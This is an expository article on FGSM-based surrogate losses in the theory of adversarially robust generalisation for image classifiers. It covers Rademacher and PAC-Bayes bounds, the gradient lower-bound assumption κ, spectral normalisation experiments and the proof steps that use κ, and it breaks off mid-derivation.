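# FGSM-based surrogate losses in adversarial generalisation theory and their gradient-magnitude assumptions

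## Background: worst-case loss, Rademacher complexity and the fast gradient sign method

An FGSM-based surrogate loss is a substitute for the loss that a classifier suffers under the worst small change to its input. Theorists use it to study whether a neural network that withstands such changes on its training data will also withstand them on new data. The worst-case loss is a maximum over every permitted change, which is hard to handle in a proof. The surrogate instead uses the loss at a single changed input, which the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack from 2014, finds with one gradient computation. The main theorems about this surrogate assume that the magnitude of the loss gradient is always at least some positive constant κ. Other theorists object to both the surrogate and the assumption, and bound the worst-case loss itself.

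### The worst-case loss and the robust generalisation gap

Changes too small for a person to notice can fool an image classifier. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They used it to make such a change to a photograph, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet then changed its answer. A different network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs they altered with FGSM, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

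Let x be an input with d coordinates, y its correct label and f a network, and let ℓ(f(x), y) measure how wrong the network's output is. An attacker may replace x by any x′ within distance ε of it. Under the sup norm, distance means the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel may move by up to ε regardless of the others. Under the Euclidean norm it means the ordinary length of the change. The adversarial loss, or worst-case loss, is the largest loss the attacker can cause:

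$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

Adversarial training looks for the network with the smallest average adversarial loss over n training examples. A user of the network cares about something else, namely the expected adversarial loss on fresh examples from the same source. The robust generalisation gap is the difference between the two:

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f),\qquad \tilde R(f)=\mathbb E\,\tilde\ell(f(x),y),\qquad \tilde R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

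In practice this gap can be very wide. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, that correctly classified about 96% of attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images. Later training methods narrowed the difference to roughly 80% against 60%, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's own run, the image network VGG-19 had a robust error of 0.02% in training and 58.92% in testing. The same architecture had a gap of only 10.45 percentage points when trained and tested without attacks.

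Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for networks of this size, so Xiao and colleagues measured robust error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes several gradient steps and pulls the result back into the permitted set after each one. They used 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. An attack that came closer to the true maximum could find more errors on both the training and test sets, so the measured gap is an estimate of the gap in the definition.

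### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

If a network is fixed before the sample is drawn, its average loss on a large sample is close to its expected loss by the law of large numbers. This argument does not apply to a trained network, because training uses the sample to choose the network. A generalisation theorem therefore has to hold for every network in the class at once, and the resulting bound is looser for more flexible classes.

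Rademacher complexity is one way to measure flexibility. Toss a fair coin for each training example and record the result as σᵢ = +1 or −1. Then search the class for the function whose values line up best with the tosses, and average the score over all possible tosses:

$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

Here h(x, y) is the loss of one network on one example, and 𝓗 is the set of all such loss functions. A class with a single member has Rademacher complexity zero, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample has complexity one half, because for every sequence of signs it contains a function equal to 1 where the sign is +1 and 0 elsewhere. Such a class can fit noise, so a good fit to the training data is little evidence of a good fit to new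 data.

The standard bound makes this precise. Suppose that the loss always lies between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample, every network f in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\;\le\;R_n(f)+2\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H)+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\eta)}{2n}},$$

where R(f) is the expected loss and R_n(f) the average loss on the sample. The last term accounts for an unlucky draw, and it is usually small. With C = 1, n = 50,000 and η = 0.01 it comes to about 0.022. Whether the bound says anything useful therefore depends almost entirely on the complexity term.

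The adversarial loss also lies between 0 and C, so the same theorem applies with the class 𝓗̃ of adversarial losses in place of 𝓗. The task is then to control 𝓡_S(𝓗̃), the adversarial Rademacher complexity. Yin and colleagues took this step, as did Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh in concurrent work, and deep networks remained the hard case in both.

Many proofs reach Rademacher complexity by counting. Call two functions ζ-close if their root-mean-square difference on the sample is at most ζ. The covering number N(ζ) is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class is ζ-close to one of them. Dudley's integral converts these counts, taken at all levels of accuracy, into a bound on complexity:

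$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H)\;\le\;\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^{D/2}\sqrt{\log N(\zeta)}\;d\zeta,$$

where D is the diameter of the class, the greatest distance between two of its members. This is the simplest form, and it applies whenever the integral is finite.

Xiao and colleagues illustrate the counting with the one-dimensional functions f_w(x) = wx, where |w| ≤ M and |x| ≤ B. Two such functions differ at x by |w₁ − w₂||x|, so weights within ζ/B of each other give outputs within ζ. A grid of about MB/ζ weights is therefore enough. For M = 10, B = 1 and ζ = 0.1, this is 100 grid points. With k weights in a ball of radius M, (3M/ζ)ᵏ points are enough to approximate the weights to within ζ, so the number of weights enters Dudley's integral only under a square root. The calculation relies on evaluating both functions at the same x, which may not hold when an attacker chooses x separately for each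 function.

### One gradient step as a solution to a simpler problem

For a network with even one hidden layer, computing the adversarial loss means maximising a function that is not concave, as Yin and colleagues point out. Such a function can have many separate peaks, and a search that climbs one of them may miss a higher one. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, call the problem generally intractable and derive the fast gradient attack from an easier one. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, at the unperturbed x. For a small perturbation δ,

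$$\ell(f(x+\delta),y)\;\approx\;\ell(f(x),y)+\delta^{\top}g.$$

Only the last term depends on δ, so the easier problem is to maximise δᵀg over permitted perturbations. The answer depends on the norm.

The sup-norm constraint limits each coordinate of δ separately, so the sum δ₁g₁ + … + δ_d g_d is largest when every δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. This gives the FGSM perturbation, δ = ε sign(g), which raises the linearised loss by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates.

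Under the Euclidean norm the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that δᵀg is at most ‖δ‖₂‖g‖₂, with equality when δ points along g. The best perturbation is therefore

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

and the linearised loss rises by ε‖g‖₂. This is the Euclidean case of the fast gradient method (FGM), the name for the same single step under a general norm. The FGSM loss is the true loss at the point FGSM produces, and the FGM loss is its Euclidean counterpart. Both use the linear approximation to choose the point and then evaluate the actual network there. One pass of backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients in ordinary training, supplies g.

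The Euclidean formula gives a step of length ε however short the gradient is, because dividing by ‖g‖₂ keeps only the gradient's direction. The formula is undefined at g = 0, and near zero a slight change in the network's weights can completely change the step's direction. The lower bound κ on the gradient's length is meant to exclude both cases.

FGSM is also closely related to PGD. In the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) shows that a single projected gradient step from x reproduces FGSM exactly if the step is large enough to overshoot ε in every coordinate. Clipping each coordinate of the perturbation back to the range from −ε to ε then leaves only the gradient's signs. Cevher adds that the single step makes sense only if the loss is approximately linear across the whole permitted region, not just at x.

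### A linear classifier, where the single step is exact

For a linear classifier, the perturbation that maximises the linear approximation of the loss also maximises the loss itself. Suppose the weights are w = (3, −2, 0.5), the input is x = (1, 1, 1) and the correct label is y = +1. The classifier predicts the sign of the score ⟨w, x⟩ = 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = y⟨w, x⟩ is positive when the score favours the correct label. Here m = 1.5 and the loss is about 0.201.

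The gradient of this loss with respect to x is −0.182 times w, or roughly (−0.547, 0.365, −0.091), with signs (−, +, −). With ε = 0.3 under the sup norm, FGSM moves the input to (0.7, 1.3, 0.7), where the score is 2.1 − 2.6 + 0.35 = −0.15. The classifier now misclassifies the example, and the loss has risen to about 0.771.

No permitted change does better. Moving the first coordinate by at most 0.3 can lower the score by at most 0.9, and the other two can lower it by at most 0.6 and 0.15. These add up to 1.65, which is exactly the fall from 1.5 to −0.15. It is also ε‖w‖₁ = 0.3 × 5.5. Yin and colleagues prove the general statement:

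$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle\;=\;y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

The linear approximation underestimates the loss in this example, predicting 0.201 + 0.3 × 0.182 × 5.5, or about 0.502, when the true value is 0.771. FGSM still finds the point of highest loss because the logistic loss always falls as the margin grows, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most also raises the loss most. FGSM needs only the correct gradient signs, which the weights of a linear classifier fix everywhere. A Euclidean attacker with the same ε would lower the score by ε‖w‖₂, about 1.09, and the classifier would still be correct by a margin of 0.41.

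The reduction in the margin, ε‖w‖₁, also explains why many small changes can do so much damage together. If the weights have average magnitude m̄, the attack lowers the margin by εm̄d, which grows with the number of coordinates d even though no coordinate changes by more than ε. As *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) recounts, Goodfellow and his co-authors likewise concluded that even a linear classifier is open to attack when the input has enough coordinates. They then conjectured that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly, which led them to FGSM.

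Having a formula for the worst case makes the generalisation theory manageable too. Yin and colleagues consider linear classifiers with ‖w‖_p ≤ W, where ‖·‖_p is the usual family of norms that includes the l1 norm at p = 1 and the Euclidean norm at p = 2. With q defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, sup-norm attacks raise the Rademacher complexity of the margins by at most

$$\varepsilon W\,\frac{d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

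A matching lower bound shows that this is the right size up to a constant factor. The extra term grows like √d under a Euclidean limit on the weights but does not grow with d under an l1 limit, as expected, since the attacker exploits the l1 norm. To check the effect of dimension, they trained linear classifiers on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, in versions with 196, 784 and 3,136 pixels and the same Euclidean length for each image. The adversarial generalisation gap grew with the number of pixels.

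The FGSM loss of a linear classifier equals its adversarial loss if the loss function strictly decreases as the margin grows. The two can differ when the model has hidden layers, so researchers then have to choose which one to analyse.

### Why the maximum breaks layer-by-layer proofs

Proofs for deep networks without an attacker usually go one layer at a time. Layer peeling, which Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro used in 2015, removes layers from the top. Take networks of depth L whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of at most M₁, …, M_L, and inputs of length at most B. The network's output is W_L ρ(h′(xᵢ)), where h′ is everything below the last layer and ρ is the activation function that acts on each unit. Taking W_L out of the sum costs a factor M_L. Removing ρ costs a factor 2, provided that ρ never stretches distances, and the common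 choice max(t, 0) does not. What remains is the sum of σᵢh′(xᵢ), which is what defines the complexity of networks of depth L − 1 on the same inputs. In symbols,

$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H_L)\;\le\;2M_L\,\mathcal R_S(\mathcal H_{L-1}).$$

Repeating the step until one linear layer remains gives a bound of order B·2ᴸ·M₁⋯M_L/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2ᴸ to √L.

Xiao and colleagues show that the same steps fail when an attacker chooses the inputs. Removing the last layer leaves the shorter network h′ evaluated at xᵢ*(h), the worst input for the full network h. The next step requires h′ evaluated at its own worst input, xᵢ*(h′). These points generally differ, so the remaining expression is not the adversarial complexity of any shallower network, and the recursion stops after one step.

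The worst-case input for the lower part of a network can differ from the worst-case input for the full network. Suppose a network has one input, its lower part computes h′(x) = x, the correct label is +1, x = 1 and ε = 0.3. An attacker who wants to lower h′ moves the input to 0.7. If a last layer with weight −1 makes the full output −x, the attacker instead moves the input to 1.3, the opposite end of the permitted interval.

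The covering argument that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky published in 2017 has the same problem. It works upwards from the input, covering the possible outputs of each layer while holding that layer's inputs fixed. This is valid without an attacker, since the inputs to layer j depend only on the training data and the layers below, which the proof has already dealt with. An attacker makes those inputs depend on the layers above as well, because it uses the whole network to choose x′. The comparison between two nearby networks also fails. In the one-dimensional example, nearby weights gave nearby outputs because both functions received the same x. Under attack, each network receives its own worst-case input, and these inputs may be far apart even when the weights are almost equal.

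One approach is to change the loss. Khim and Loh replaced the adversarial loss with one based on what they call a tree transformation of the network, and Yin and colleagues used a semidefinite relaxation, a type of convex optimisation problem, for networks with one hidden layer. Farnia and colleagues analysed the loss under FGM, and Qingyi Gao and Xiao Wang analysed the FGSM loss in 2021. An FGSM or FGM input still depends on the network, but through an explicit formula, so a proof can bound how much the input changes when the weights change. The proof uses κ at that step. Xiao and colleagues instead keep the maximum and change the proof. They compare each pair of networks at a single perturbed input chosen for that pair, and they cover the weights instead of the layers' outputs.

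## The case for bounding the FGSM loss

Ideal adversarial training would solve the maximisation problem for every training image and re-solve it as the weights change. Farnia and colleagues describe the resulting examples as "NP-hard to obtain", which means that no known algorithm finds them efficiently in general. Developers instead train on examples from an attack that is practical to run, and a single gradient step takes little compute. When Farnia and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 for 40 passes through the data, ordinary training took 229 seconds, FGM training took 407, and training with 15 steps of PGD took 2,917.

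FGM training minimises the average FGM loss on the training set, so a theorem about that loss shows directly whether the training's success carries over to new images.

A generalisation bound on the FGM loss is also easier to evaluate. The bound contains the training loss, which can be computed exactly with one gradient per example. For the adversarial loss, an attack such as PGD gives only an estimate, which may be too low, and an upper bound calculated from it may then be false.

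The explicit formula for the FGM input also lets theorists reuse methods they developed for networks without an attacker, after some extra work to control the gradient. However, the result applies only to an attacker who takes exactly the FGM step.

### Margins and noisy weights

Farnia and colleagues build on a 2017 proof by Behnam Neyshabur and co-authors that bounds a network's error rate in terms of margins when there is no attacker. For a network that gives each label a score, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. If the correct label scores 2.0 and the highest score among the others is 1.4, the margin is 0.6. Yin and colleagues note that margin-based bounds tend to match experiments, while several older techniques give bounds too large to be informative.

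Let δ be the FGM perturbation and γ a threshold. The FGM margin error is the probability that the margin on the perturbed input is at most γ:

$$E^{\mathrm{fgm}}_\gamma(f)=\Pr\Big[f(x+\delta)_y\le\gamma+\max_{j\ne y}f(x+\delta)_j\Big].$$

With γ = 0, this is the ordinary error rate under attack, counting ties as errors. The training version, Ê, is the fraction of training examples that fail the same test. The network in the example above passes at γ = 0.5 and fails at γ = 1. The attack uses the gradient of a smooth training loss, because the margin error is a step function with no useful gradient.

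The proof uses PAC-Bayes analysis, which rests on how much random noise one can add to a network's weights before its outputs change noticeably. Take first a network with no attacker. Suppose that Gaussian noise in the weights has at least an even chance of changing no score by more than γ/4, whatever the input. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the training sample,

$$E_0(f)\;\le\;\hat E_\gamma(f)+4\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log(6n/\eta)}{n-1}}.$$

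KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a reference distribution that does not depend on the training data. If the reference is a Gaussian centred at zero, and both distributions have standard deviation ξ in every weight, KL equals ‖w‖²/(2ξ²), where w lists all the weights. More noise therefore means a smaller bound. With ‖w‖² = 100, n = 50,000 and η = 0.01, setting ξ = 0.1 gives a last term of about 1.27, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. If the network can tolerate ξ = 0.5, the term falls to about 0.26.

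How much noise a deep network tolerates depends on its spectral norms. If Uᵢ is the noise in layer i, and its spectral norm is at most 1/L of that layer's own, the output for an input of length at most B moves by at most

$$e\,B\left(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2\right)\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|U_i\|_2}{\|W_i\|_2}.$$

The product arises because each layer can amplify a disturbance by up to its spectral norm. Networks with large norms can therefore tolerate only a little noise, which makes the KL term large.

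The noise changes the gradient as well as the scores, so an FGM attack produces a different input for the noisy network. Farnia and colleagues must also bound this change in the input, which requires the gradient lower bound κ.

### The theorem of Farnia and colleagues

Consider networks with L layers and h units in each hidden layer, and inputs of Euclidean length at most B. The theorem concerns FGM attacks of Euclidean size ε. With probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the sample, every network in the class satisfies

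$$E^{\mathrm{fgm}}_0(f)\;\le\;\hat E^{\mathrm{fgm}}_\gamma(f)+\mathcal O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{(B+\varepsilon)^2L^2h\log(Lh)\,\Phi(f)+L\log\frac{Ln\log M}{\eta}}{\gamma^2 n}}\right).$$

The complexity term Φ is

$$\Phi(f)=\left\{P\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,P\sum_{i=1}^{L}\prod_{j=1}^{i}\|W_j\|_2\right)\right\}^2\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2},\qquad P=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2.$$

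Each layer's spectral norm must lie within a factor M of the geometric mean of the layers' spectral norms. The constant M appears only as log log M, so it has little effect. Each ratio in the final sum lies between 1 and the rank of its matrix, and rescaling the matrix does not change the ratio.

Setting ε = 0 gives the bound for networks without an attacker. The attack lengthens the inputs from B to B + ε and multiplies P by the expression in round brackets. That expression has the form 1 + εβ̄/κ, where β̄ is an upper bound on the smoothness constant β, the fastest rate at which the loss gradient can change as the input moves. The ratio εβ̄/κ compares the most the gradient could change over a distance ε with the shortest length the gradient may have. Farnia and colleagues interpret κ as "a baseline for measuring the attack power ε".

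Φ can grow quickly with the spectral norms. Suppose there are three layers and ε/κ = 1. If every spectral norm is 1, then P = 1, the sum of partial products is 3, and the expression in braces is 1 × (1 + 3) = 4. If every norm is 2, then P = 8, the sum of partial products is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, and the expression is 8 × (1 + 112) = 904. Doubling the norms thus makes the expression 226 times as large. Larger weights also tend to raise the scores and therefore the margins, which allows a larger γ. This can offset the growth in P outside the round brackets, but not the rise from 4 to 113 inside them, at least while κ stays the same.

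Farnia and colleagues also proved a bound for PGD, again using κ, and one for Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM). In WRM the attacker may move the input any distance, but its objective includes a penalty of λ‖δ‖²/2. If λ exceeds the smoothness constant, the penalty outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, so the attacker's objective has a single peak, which gradient ascent can find. The complexity term for WRM has 1/(λ − β̄) in place of the FGM version's ε/κ, so κ does not appear. The theorem requires β̄ to be smaller than λ by a fixed proportion, so λ must be large if the spectral norms are large.

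### What the theorem assumes

The activation function must send 0 to 0, and neither the function nor its derivative may change faster than its argument. Tanh and the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals t for positive t and eᵗ − 1 otherwise, meet these conditions. ReLU, max(t, 0), is the most familiar activation but fails them because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at the origin. A small change in the weights can move a unit's input across 0 and change the loss gradient abruptly.

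The training loss must meet the same two conditions, so both the loss and its gradient must be 1-Lipschitz as functions of the network's scores. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, narrowly fails the first condition because its gradient can have length √2. Dividing the loss by √2 fixes this without changing the direction of the attack, but it shortens every gradient by the same factor.

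The remaining condition is the lower bound on the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x),y)\|_2\;\ge\;\kappa>0.$$

The gradient assumption is strong because it must hold for every network in the class, every label, and every input within ε of the support of the data. On CIFAR-10, the FGM attack uses only the gradient for an image's correct label at the original image. The theorem also requires a gradient of length κ for the nine wrong labels, and at every point the attacker could reach. PGD does need gradients at perturbed points, and its theorem uses the same assumptions.

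The assumption must also hold, with the same κ, for every network in the class, which has to include every network that training might have picked. Farnia and colleagues measured gradient lengths in trained networks and took the results as support for the assumption, but such measurements can cover only the networks and inputs examined.

### Test accuracy with smaller spectral norms

Since Φ grows so fast with the spectral norms, the theorem suggests keeping them small during training. Farnia and colleagues did this by spectral normalisation. They chose a cap s and, whenever the spectral norm of a layer exceeded it, divided the layer's weights by the ratio of the two:

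$$W\;\leftarrow\;\frac{W}{\max(1,\|W\|_2/s)}.$$

With s = 1.6, a layer of norm 3.2 has its weights halved, while a layer of norm 1.2 is unchanged. The value of s was chosen by comparing four to six candidates on 500 held-out examples. The Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 used ε ≈ 2.44, which is 5% of the average length of an image.

The table gives their accuracies for AlexNet on CIFAR-10, as fractions, before and after the cap. The two PGD rows for the standard network differ in the norm that limits the attack.

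| Network and training attack | Train, no cap | Test, no cap | Train, capped | Test, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, none | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| AlexNet, FGM | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| AlexNet, FGSM | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| AlexNet, PGD (Euclidean) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| AlexNet, PGD (sup norm) | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| AlexNet with ELU, FGM | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
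| AlexNet with ELU, PGD (Euclidean) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

For FGM, the gap between training and test accuracy fell from 44 points to 30, and test accuracy rose by 9 points. For Euclidean PGD, the gap fell from 49 points to 30, and test accuracy rose by 12. The gap shrank the most under FGSM, from 49 points to 11, but mostly because training accuracy dropped by a third, and test accuracy rose by only 5 points.

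The gains extended beyond AlexNet. Farnia and colleagues tried 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, with datasets including MNIST and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers. To two decimal places, test accuracy rose in 31 combinations and did not change in the other 11, six of which used ordinary training without an attack.

Strictly, the theorem does not apply to the standard AlexNet in these runs, because that network uses ReLU. Farnia and colleagues respond that ELU and ReLU networks generalised similarly. The two FGM rows support this for test accuracy, which rose by 8 and 9 points, but training accuracy under the cap was 0.68 for ELU and 0.93 for ReLU.

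Another comparison gives better evidence that the spectral norm itself matters. An earlier normalisation method by Takeru Miyato and colleagues divides a convolutional layer's kernel (the small grid of weights that slides across the image) by the kernel's own spectral norm. But the kernel passes over each pixel several times, so the whole layer can amplify a change in that pixel by more than the kernel's norm. When Farnia and colleagues used this method to aim for a norm of 1.60, the two convolutional layers of AlexNet ended up at 7.72 and 7.45. Under PGD training, the network fitted its training set perfectly and reached a validation accuracy of 0.55. When the layers' actual norms were held to 1.60, training accuracy was 0.92 and validation accuracy was 0.60.

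Still, other forms of regularisation also helped in the same PGD setting, raising validation accuracy from 0.48 with none to 0.52 with dropout, 0.54 with batch normalisation and 0.55 with weight decay. Spectral normalisation did best, but Farnia and colleagues had tuned its cap and reported only one setting each for dropout and weight decay. Small spectral norms would also improve the bound for networks without an attacker, so these accuracies support the general advice more than the particular factor ε/κ.

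They also tested whether the networks could fit random labels on the training images, which is possible only by memorising them. Adversarial training alone barely slowed AlexNet's memorisation. Spectral normalisation made memorising much harder, even at caps that kept or improved accuracy on the true labels. Spectral normalisation also tightened the margin bounds, by a factor of about 100 for ordinary training and about 100,000 for FGM and PGD. These factors only compare one bound with another, so the smaller bound may still be above 1, which is too large to limit an error rate.

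### A bound that does not grow with depth

The bound of Farnia and colleagues depends explicitly on the depth L, even when every spectral norm is 1. Gao and Wang removed this dependence for networks with low-rank weight matrices in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, which appeared in 2021 in the *Journal of Statistical Theory and Practice*. Their paper concerns FGSM under the sup norm and uses Rademacher complexity instead of PAC-Bayes.

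In *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, Gao describes the main idea as treating a deep network as a shallow one followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. A matrix of rank r reduces its input to r numbers and then expands them to the full width of the layer. If a layer has 1,000 units and its matrix has rank 2, everything that later layers compute is a function of two numbers. If those layers have spectral norms of at most 1 and an activation that does not stretch distances, that function does not stretch distances either, however many layers there are. A single class therefore contains the functions computed by the later layers of networks of every depth, and a bound for that class holds for all of them.

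This is worthwhile only if the rank is small, because the logarithm of the covering number for Lipschitz functions of r variables grows roughly like (1/ζ)ʳ, where ζ is the accuracy. At ζ = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 for one variable and 100,000 for five. Ordinary training does not force exact low rank, so the theorem applies to networks deliberately constrained to have it.

Gao reports that the bound also depends less on width than earlier bounds. A review in the MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, concludes that adversarial learning through FGSM is theoretically easier than earlier work had proposed. That seems too strong. A smaller upper bound shows that the earlier bounds were loose for this class of networks, but it doesn't change how difficult the learning problem is.

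Gao and Wang also proved that the networks have a larger Rademacher complexity under attack than under natural training, which involves no attack. Gao calls this the adversarial Rademacher complexity, although it is defined here over FGSM losses and the term usually refers to worst-case losses. The result fits the wider generalisation gaps that experimenters observe, but it does not prove that every adversarially trained network has a wider gap, since complexity only limits how large the gap can be. Gao adds that weight normalisation can limit the effect of the attack.

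In the experiments, which used synthetic data, the complexity did not depend on depth when the weight matrices had low rank, as the theorem predicts. This checks the mathematics under the conditions it assumes, but leaves open how well the bound describes image networks with full-rank weight matrices.

Gao and Wang need a gradient condition too. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a later paper on robust generalisation, gives it as

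$$\|\nabla\ell(f(x),y)\|\ge\kappa\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ in the domain},$$

and adds that κ appears in the denominator of the final bound. The effect of the attack is therefore limited only if κ is not too small. *Bridging the Gap* calls this a strong assumption, and *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* counts both Gao and Wang's paper and that of Farnia and colleagues among those with unrealistic assumptions.

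*Bridging the Gap* does not specify which norm the condition uses, and the choice matters for FGSM. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.001) and a slight change in the weights turns it into (1, −0.001). Its Euclidean length stays just over 1, so a condition with κ = 1 holds throughout. The Euclidean FGM step hardly changes, because the gradient's direction changes by only about 0.002 radians. The FGSM step goes from (ε, ε) to (ε, −ε), a jump of 2ε in the second coordinate. Ruling out such jumps by gradient size alone would require every coordinate to stay away from zero. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is a far stronger condition than a lower bound on the gradient's Euclidean length.

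## How the gradient lower bound enters the proof, and why the bound grows as it shrinks

In the PAC-Bayes proof of Farnia and colleagues, noise in the weights changes both the network and the input that an FGM attacker chooses. The proof bounds the change in the network with an existing result and uses κ to bound the change in the input.

### Two networks and two attacked inputs

Let f be the trained network and f′ the same network with noise in its weights. FGM perturbs an input x by δ when it attacks f and by δ′ when it attacks f′. The proof must show that f′(x + δ′) is close to f(x + δ). It goes by way of f(x + δ′), the output of the original network at the noisy network's attacked input:

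$$\|f'(x+\delta')-f(x+\delta)\|_2\le\|f'(x+\delta')-f(x+\delta')\|_2+\|f(x+\delta')-f(x+\delta)\|_2.$$

The first distance on the right-hand side is between two networks' outputs at the same input. The bound for networks without an attacker applies to it once the maximum input length is raised from B to B + ε. The second distance is between the outputs of a single network at inputs perturbed by δ and δ′. The network increases distances by at most a factor of P, the product of its spectral norms, so this second distance is at most P‖δ′ − δ‖₂.

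The remaining term is ‖δ′ − δ‖₂. Both perturbations have length ε, so they are at most 2ε apart, but the proof needs a bound that shrinks with the noise. Covering-number proofs need a similar bound because they rely on networks with nearby weights having nearby losses.

Without a condition on the gradient, two almost identical networks can have very different FGM losses. Suppose the input is a single number x and the loss near x = 0 is 1 + θx + x³, where θ is a weight. The gradient at x = 0 is θ. With ε = 0.5 and θ = 0.001, FGM moves the input from 0 to 0.5, where the loss is 1.1255. If noise changes θ to −0.001, FGM moves the input to −0.5, where the loss is 0.8755. A change of 0.002 in one weight lowers the FGM loss by 0.25. The worst-case loss falls by only 0.001, because x = 0.5 is the worst input for both networks.

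### Dividing a gradient by its length

Let g and g′ be the loss gradients of f and f′ at x. The Euclidean FGM perturbations are ε times g/‖g‖₂ and ε times g′/‖g′‖₂. If both gradients have length at least κ, then

$$\left\|\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}-\frac{g'}{\|g'\|_2}\right\|_2\le\frac{\|g-g'\|_2}{\kappa}.$$

The proof uses the ball of radius κ around the origin. Neither gradient is inside it, so the nearest point of the ball to g is κg/‖g‖₂, and the nearest point to g′ is κg′/‖g′‖₂. Replacing two points by their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. The two points on the ball are therefore at most ‖g − g′‖₂ apart, and dividing by κ gives the inequality.

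Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them farther apart. To prove this, let p and p′ be the points in the set nearest to z and z′. The segment from p to p′ lies inside the set, so moving along it from p cannot bring us closer to z, and therefore (z − p)ᵀ(p′ − p) ≤ 0. Similarly, (z′ − p′)ᵀ(p − p′) ≤ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives ‖p − p′‖₂² ≤ (z − z′)ᵀ(p − p′), and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives ‖p − p′‖₂ ≤ ‖z − z′‖₂.

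The constant 1/κ cannot be smaller, because two gradients of length exactly κ are already on the ball and give equality. If κ = 0.001 and ε = 0.5, and noise turns the gradient (0.001, 0) into (−0.001, 0), the gradient changes by 0.002 but the perturbation changes by 1, which moves the perturbed input to the opposite side of x. For a gradient of length 1, a change of the same size, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.002), changes the perturbation by about 0.001.

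The inequality fails at g = 0. The limit of g/‖g‖₂ depends on the direction from which g approaches zero, so no value at g = 0 would make the function continuous.

Farnia and colleagues prove a version with 2/κ in place of 1/κ. If g is the longer gradient, they write the difference as

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|}-\frac{g'}{\|g'\|}=\frac{g-g'}{\|g\|}-\frac{\|g\|-\|g'\|}{\|g\|}\cdot\frac{g'}{\|g'\|},$$

where each term on the right has length at most ‖g − g′‖/‖g‖. This argument works for any norm, and only the longer gradient has to reach κ. That is a real advantage, because noise may carry f′ outside the class of networks that the theorem's assumption covers.

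Massera and Schäffer proved the inequality in 1958, according to *A Characterization of Inner Product Spaces Related to the Skew-Angular Distance* (2013). Baronti and Papini later showed that the constant 2 is the best possible in every Banach space (a complete normed space), according to *Some aspects of generalized Dunkl-Williams constant in Banach spaces* (2025). Two gradients that point in opposite directions come arbitrarily close to equality when one has length κ and the length of the other approaches zero. The constant drops to 1 only because the projection proof uses the Euclidean norm and requires both gradients to have length at least κ.

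### From noise in the weights to ε/κ

The proof next bounds ‖g − g′‖₂. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is a product of the weight matrices, the slopes of the activations and the slope of the loss at the network's scores. Noise changes the matrices directly, and it changes the activation slopes by changing the input to each activation. The proof uses the smoothness of the activation to limit how much these slopes can change.

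Let uᵢ be the spectral norm of the noise in layer i divided by the spectral norm of that layer's weights. If every uᵢ is at most 1/L, Farnia and colleagues show by induction over the layers that

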